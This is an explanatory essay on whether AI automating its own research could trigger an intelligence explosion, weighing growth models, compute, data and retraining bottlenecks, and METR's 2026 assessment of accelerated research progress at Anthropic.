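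Training runs could get shorter as software improves. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, and Davidson and Houlden got broadly the same results when they included retraining in their simulation. Neither argument requires training times to reach zero, so both are compatible with Ord's view that training times will eventually stop falling.

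If they do, Ord thinks progress could go through several phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each generation still improves efficiency by the same factor. Growth finally levels off as the software approaches its limits.

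Measurements taken partway through might not show which course progress would follow. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it might seem to be heading for infinity, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching it. A measured r above 1 is evidence that progress will accelerate, but returns can change outside the measured range. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how much the loop was speeding up.

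Matching all human thought requires a 27,000-fold gain in efficiency. If each generation took at least three months, about the length of a leading training run today, and was four times as efficient as the last, that gain would take eight generations, or at least two years. To achieve it in one year, a company would need four generations that were each about 13 times as efficient as the one before.

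## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

In the growth equation, AI does all the research, and more research labour always brings faster progress. Real research also takes experiments, training runs and data, and AI can't yet do every part of the work.

Some obstacles would delay the loop but not stop it from accelerating. If every improvement took twice as long to find, δ in the equation would halve but r would stay the same, so progress that was going to accelerate still would. Obstacles that get worse as software improves are more serious, because they lower r and can push it below 1.

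### Research tasks that AI can't do

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of why this is implausible. The equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

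Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which have to get done. AI can then improve either in efficiency, by getting more work out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it already does, or in capability, by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

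Improving only capability fails for another reason. A fixed stock of chips would supply the same total amount of machine labour, spread over more and more tasks, while each new idea would take more work to find.

For progress to keep accelerating, both have to improve fast enough:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ describes how well research divides among more workers, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. It lies between 0 and 1 in this model, and the higher it is, the less the human tasks hold back the rest.

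Each time the total amount of research done doubles, efficiency and the limit that human-only tasks place on research output must both more than double. AI never has to do every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, according to a blend of four disputed measurements that gives half the weight to falling inference prices. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown by about 0.86 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

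Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They show that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The spread of human working time across METR's tasks suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

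| | Central estimate | Median of simulated cases | 95% interval | Cases above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The simulation used 200,000 combinations of inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of cases, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

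The estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1 that small changes in how it is calculated can put it on either side. The inference-price measurement alone, which is the closest to the quantity used in the model, would give about 1.4. One of the other three measurements, which counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, would give about 0.1. The choice of staff figures matters just as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise the estimate to about 4.

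The capability estimate has a larger margin above 1, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 15 of the tasks it is based on took people more than four hours, and METR says its tasks are tidier than real work, with automatic scoring and clear goals. If AI improves faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, the human share of research will shrink more slowly than the estimate implies.

The model also leaves out two things that could speed up progress. It assumes AI never takes over research completely, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task. But it also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles.

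### Experiments and the chips they need

If an automated workforce grows a thousandfold on a fixed stock of chips, it has far more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on. How much this slows the feedback loop depends on how easily extra researchers can substitute for computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a month. If every discovery takes one researcher and one experiment, hiring ten more researchers achieves nothing, and the elasticity is 0. If researchers can partly make up for missing experiments by designing better ones or choosing more carefully which to run, the elasticity is higher. When the elasticity is below 1, but not otherwise, a fixed supply of chips sets a maximum speed of discovery that no number of researchers can exceed.

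A standard formula in economics makes this precise:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity, so it is negative when the elasticity is below 1. In the next table, K stays at 1 while L increases.

| Elasticity | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
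| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | No maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI have used this formula to argue that a software explosion would be short-lived. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they took one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Tom Davidson quotes and answers the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By his calculation, an elasticity of 0.7 means that software progress could never exceed about six times its current speed. Progress would start to slow as it neared that limit, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while the number of experiments stayed the same.

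In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Some of the companies were founded late in that period, so the data cover only 27 company-years.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use chips in place of people will buy much more computing power per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. As an equation:

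ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff, and ln is the natural logarithm. Computing became far cheaper over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee. A shortage of compute would then be no great obstacle, because researchers could largely make up for it.

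Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with one change, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. If researchers could easily replace experiments, the companies would have shifted their spending towards staff, but they kept paying for the experiments. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

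The two estimates use the same companies and years, but differ on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%.

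### Whether experiments get cheaper too

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Over longer periods the measured elasticity tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might do that in weeks. The studies also compare different numbers of workers, but not workers of different ability. In one survey, eight AI researchers' median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best.

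Davidson also finds a maximum speedup of six times implausibly low. Unlimited brilliant researchers could stop failing experiments early and improve every part of the software. They could also run smaller experiments, testing an idea at a thousandth of full size, something a washing-machine factory cannot do.

His most important reply is that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow at the same rate, so it doesn't matter how easily one can replace the other. The condition for acceleration is then λ > β, as it was when labour was the only input.

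This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of a fixed ability. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, the experiments grow with the models, and the chips can run no more of them than before. Davidson replies that progress in algorithms didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

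That record is some evidence against a strict limit, but it can't show what would happen if the total supply of computing power stopped growing, because that supply grew rapidly throughout the decade. Some methods also help mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, concedes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

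Ho and Whitfill's three central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so halving them would put them all below 1. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate from 3 to 1.7 for a similar reason, so halving it would partly count the same problem twice.

A fixed supply of chips can slow research even if it sets no maximum speed. At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so they would divide r by three if the supply of chips for experiments stopped growing.

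Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With ten times the labour, progress would be 2.8 times as fast at −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at 0, but with 100,000 times the labour, it would be 20 times as fast at −0.2 and 316 times as fast at 0. A shortage of chips might therefore do little to slow the early part of an explosion but still cut short the later part. His earlier report with Eth assumed a ρ of 0, which he later thought was probably a bit too high. He gives a tentative 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

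A company can also escape the limit by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. This strengthens the loop, but adding computing power takes longer than changing software and depends on events outside the laboratory. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

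### Training runs that take months

A better training method doesn't improve the automated researchers until a company has used it to train them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this delay in two ways.

In the first argument, software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled if no retraining were needed. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs to double the pace of the whole cycle. It can do that by using a sixth doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

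The second estimate, from a simple spreadsheet, gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all the research and measures the time until software efficiency becomes infinite in the equation. No real system would reach that point, but the times are useful for comparison.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
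|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two estimates differ because the first assumes that companies automate research gradually and shorten their training runs along the way, while the second assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, when training still takes one to three months. Leading models still take about three months to train, which is closer to the second case. In that case, Forethought thinks the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months.

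Even the spreadsheet may be too optimistic, because it assumes the company can keep training the same model, with half of its computing power going to research and half to further training with the newest methods. A fundamentally new architecture would usually require a new model, and the company would then lose much of the benefit of its earlier training.

The main way around the delay is to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Better instructions, better tools, lower-precision arithmetic and short rounds of extra training can all take effect quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own kernels is one example. Such gains could keep progress going during the months between training runs, at least until there are none left to find.

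### Running short of data

Each generation of models has learned from more text and more practice tasks than the one before, but the supply of good human writing is limited. Davidson distinguishes between needing more of the same data, better data, and data on skills that a company's existing data don't cover.

He worries least about the quantity of data. More efficient AI needs less computation and data to reach the same ability, so the software feedback loop doesn't depend on a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

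Data quality is more of a problem. Much of the measured progress in software may have come from better data, as it did in Patel and Han's experiments. Companies have obtained those data from people, by filtering human writing or paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, nobody can supply better examples, and AI has to use scarce computing power to make its own. Davidson thinks it can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but he expects data quality to improve more slowly from then on.

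New ideas create a further difficulty, which he calls a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer well because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about the new design. A person could learn it from a few papers, but current AI needs far more examples. Even if AI systems match human researchers on existing methods, they could therefore fall behind on the methods they invent until they have produced enough teaching material of their own.

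Davidson argues that these handicaps slow every stage by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50% longer, but if the steps were already getting shorter, they would continue to do so. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. Checking answers could become harder as AI moves further beyond what human experts understand. Each step would then take more effort than the one before, and r would fall. Davidson suggests testing this by looking at the many areas where companies already train on data close to the best that people can produce. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

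Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, expects a lack of data to cause problems before the loop begins. Reed argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn on the job, such as running huge computer clusters or judging which ideas deserve an experiment, and that most of this knowledge is unwritten. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, collecting the first useful recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. In his view, many small delays like these could make an intelligence explosion take several years longer.

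Money doesn't remove all of these delays. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts. To train models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read, for instance, his company needs people skilled at devising such attacks, and few are available. Davidson accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and disagrees with the sceptics mainly about what happens afterwards.

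### Fields where feedback is slow

A computer can test a program in seconds, but much other work takes far longer to judge. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because developers must limit how quickly they test each version on real roads. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

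Davidson replies that a method of learning can transfer to a new field even when the skills don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people, companies could apply it to other jobs with modest amounts of data. A thousand people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

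McIntyre doubts that such recordings would be structured enough for current methods, although a more efficient learning method might need less structure. Neither a better method nor more recordings would shorten a 60-year drug trial, and Transformer finds that optimists and sceptics mostly agree about such delays. These delays are largely outside the software loop, which needs only AI research to advance, but they would limit what the owner of a very capable system could do with it.

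### Gains in only some parts of research

AI could also speed up some parts of its own development and leave others almost untouched. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking a result takes little time or compute. A computer can quickly measure whether new code makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture is better may take a large training run. The gains that OpenAI attributed to Sol came from tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

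Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55% of what it was. A second tenfold gain cuts it to 50.5%, and a third to 50.05%. Together, these gains make the process a thousand times as efficient but only about double overall efficiency.

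The feedback loop could also slow or stop if software has little room left to improve. For example, kernels that already reach half of a chip's potential can at most double in efficiency. Other kinds of software may have much more room.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, and r measured during this period could be above 1. Progress slows again once the remaining parts dominate, unless AI has become able to improve those too. Early evidence of acceleration is therefore hard to interpret, because a spurt could at first look like the start of a lasting explosion.

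The loop could also keep accelerating but produce only narrow abilities. It can sustain itself with AI that is good at improving algorithms, a well-defined task with measurable results, even if that AI is poor at management, diplomacy and most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency must keep improving them. That link would weaken if, for example, practical fields lacked the necessary data.

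They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics, software and computational chemistry could advance rapidly while messier fields progress slowly. A company in that position might run an enormous number of excellent AI programmers on its chips but still be unable to do what the forecast requires, which is to outdo humanity in every kind of intellectual work.

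Narrow progress could quickly become broad if a narrow system, trying to raise its benchmark score, discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. Davidson expects an intelligence explosion to produce a similar discovery. It is unknown whether researchers would find such a method by optimising measurable tasks. Reed thinks even a very good automated researcher would be weakest at inventing new approaches.

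### Testing the compute limit

Ho and Whitfill propose assigning computing budgets to research teams at random, which would directly measure how much a shortage of computing power holds research back. If teams with a tenth as much computing power as others found nearly as many improvements, a fixed stock of chips would be a weaker obstacle than the manufacturing estimates suggest.

That result would mean little if the improvements worked only in small models. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want researchers to take methods that succeed in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If the gains usually carried over, an automated workforce could do most of its research on cheap experiments. They propose other trials that vary data and algorithms independently, because a software explosion would be less likely if most past progress came from better data.

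Randomised trials with human researchers are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers instead, which would also test the kind of labour that matters for the forecast. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they expect little from doubling the staff alone but a lot from doubling both, their answers would support the view that computing power limits progress.

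Testing whether methods still work at the scale of the leading models is the hardest part. A full test takes as much computing power as training one of those models, so only a few companies could run one.

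## What research speed inside AI companies shows so far

AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so their records should show whether progress has become faster. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic opened some of its records to METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the supporting evidence, which Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

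### METR's findings

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

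The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into a single score and adjusts for how hard each test is, so researchers can compare models scored on different tests. Anthropic's version adds the company's internal tests.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

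METR's other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

Based on all its evidence, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and easily checked answers.

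METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

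People still did the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

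Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

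Readers can therefore examine the scores behind the 1.9 but not the main reasons for the 80%. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic described its research speedup differently in the public and private versions of its August risk report. Brinsa reports that the public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that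 is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because the company adopted a known technique later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain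 OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist asks why large-scale training in reasoning shouldn't explain both accelerations.

This explanation relies only on public data and fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped in late 2025. It doesn't rule out that AI's contribution has grown since then, which METR inferred partly from non-public evidence.

A single large improvement could also account for part of the rise. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's previous best. Moving to a larger model can raise scores once without speeding up later research.

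Extra chips for research may also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because most of a company's research compute can go to experiments. This matters for the forecast because a developer with a fixed number of chips couldn't add experimental compute in the same way.

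### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own figures on how much AI contributes. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure for AI-written code, and Patel reports Anthropic's share of AI-led work and OpenAI's spending on agents. The other figures in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Reported figure | What it counts |
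|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | 80% by May 2026 | Code accepted into the company's shared software |
| Anthropic's accepted code per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Lines of code, whatever their value |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, over 26% in August | The share of work with Claude in the leading role |
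| Claude against human researchers in research decisions | Better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models | The quality of individual choices |
| Agent use by OpenAI's heaviest-using 10% of researchers | About $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026, over $7,000 by the end of August | The cost of the agents' work |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | How the company divides its chips |

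None of these figures measures how fast models improve. Engineers aren't necessarily five times as productive when Claude writes 80% of the code, because they still have to decide what to build, check the code and wait for experiments. AI can also make code so easy to produce that people ask for more than they need. OpenAI's 100-fold rise could mean that coding AI's share of research compute grew from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%.

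Spending is better evidence that researchers value the help, because chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time. But OpenAI's dollar figures cover only the heaviest users, and they measure research inputs, not results. The comparison of research decisions is closer to measuring the ability the feedback loop depends on, although choosing well at one step is easier than running a whole project.

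Staff estimates are harder still to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Informal polls on the company's internal chat later gave figures as high as 12 times, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the wording of its survey question and how long people spent on their answers.

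AI can also speed up work more than it increases the value produced. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median person reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. After a follow-up, METR (2026) thinks AI probably was saving programmers time by early 2026, but the new data are very weak evidence of how much.

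### How much help the loop needs

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each gain in capability would have to help research for progress to accelerate by itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the r of the growth equation. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. To find the value of efficiency in index points, they compared models trained with different amounts of compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that software efficiency has the same effect. The remaining number must then be at least:

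1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15% per point

An efficiency gain of roughly 15% adds one point to a model's score. If the improved model makes research 15% more productive, the research can support another gain of the same size and the cycle keeps its pace. If productivity rises by more than 15%, the cycle speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition for keeping pace if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

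The estimate of what has actually happened starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, so Cunningham and colleagues start from no gain at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey implies, each point multiplied it by:

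4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or a gain of 9%

On these figures, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, and the true gain may have been smaller. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that researchers were working only about 1.55 times as fast, which would give a gain of about 3% per point. Labour is also only one input to research. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles research output, which would give a gain of about 4% per point.

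But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have helped much more than earlier ones. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% in total, the last eight would each have raised it by about 16%, enough to pass the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It was calculated with efficiency growing threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. At that rate, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

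### Whether the gains will compound

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that METR's result implies researchers have sped up far more than progress has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra finds that the acceleration, naively extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

How much faster software must improve to double the overall rate of progress depends on how much of the old progress came from software. If software supplied half and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast. If software supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

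Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the present figure to about ten times the labour, as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work each day.

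Tadepalli's objection also applies here. In a model where labour has a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, tripling the pace of software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if compute follows its earlier trend. If Anthropic increased both together, it would need only three times as much of each. Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but METR has a low opinion of those polls, so they only weakly support it.

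The extrapolation holds only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down. The scores don't yet show this. Compounding gains would make the line of scores curve upwards, but according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's progress on the public index has been roughly a straight line since late 2025, though steeper than before. A slight curve would be hard to see with so few models and such noisy data, but the steeper slope fits a one-off increase in speed just as well.

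The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is too weak to run away. In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate relies on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so it shares that model's uncertain inputs. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 would put the loop at about a fifth of the required strength, at the favourable end of Naam's range, while the staff survey's fourfold figure would put it at more than half.

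Naam also argued that progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's figures are evidence of some speedup, at least at Anthropic, but a doubled pace isn't runaway acceleration. Naam and Cotra both start from the fact that ideas get harder to find, and they could both be right about the past year even if they disagree about the next. Naam infers that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace, while Cotra infers from the doubled pace that AI must already be contributing a great deal.

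Tom Davidson has argued that an explosion is plausible. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he expects AI to take over all AI research sooner than he previously thought, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks a doubling achieved through extra labour rules out the strictest claims that experimental compute limits research, though he accepts that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. If Anthropic's research compute grew to match the labour, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling is weaker evidence against those claims.

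### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Patel expects AI to succeed in AI research as it recently has in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By late 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

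Ord objects that AI systems can prove theorems but show little sign of being able to ask profound questions or open new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't need a deep theory of why. They gain from testing many combinations of known ideas, which AI does tirelessly. His example is the Transformer. Its central mechanism existed before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

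Patel's main premise is that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems whose answers experiments can check. The Transformer partly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues found its advantage over the LSTM even in small models, so an automated search using little compute could have detected it. But the example benefits from hindsight, because a search in 2015 would also have produced many designs that looked promising and failed in larger models, a risk that doesn't arise when checking a formal proof.

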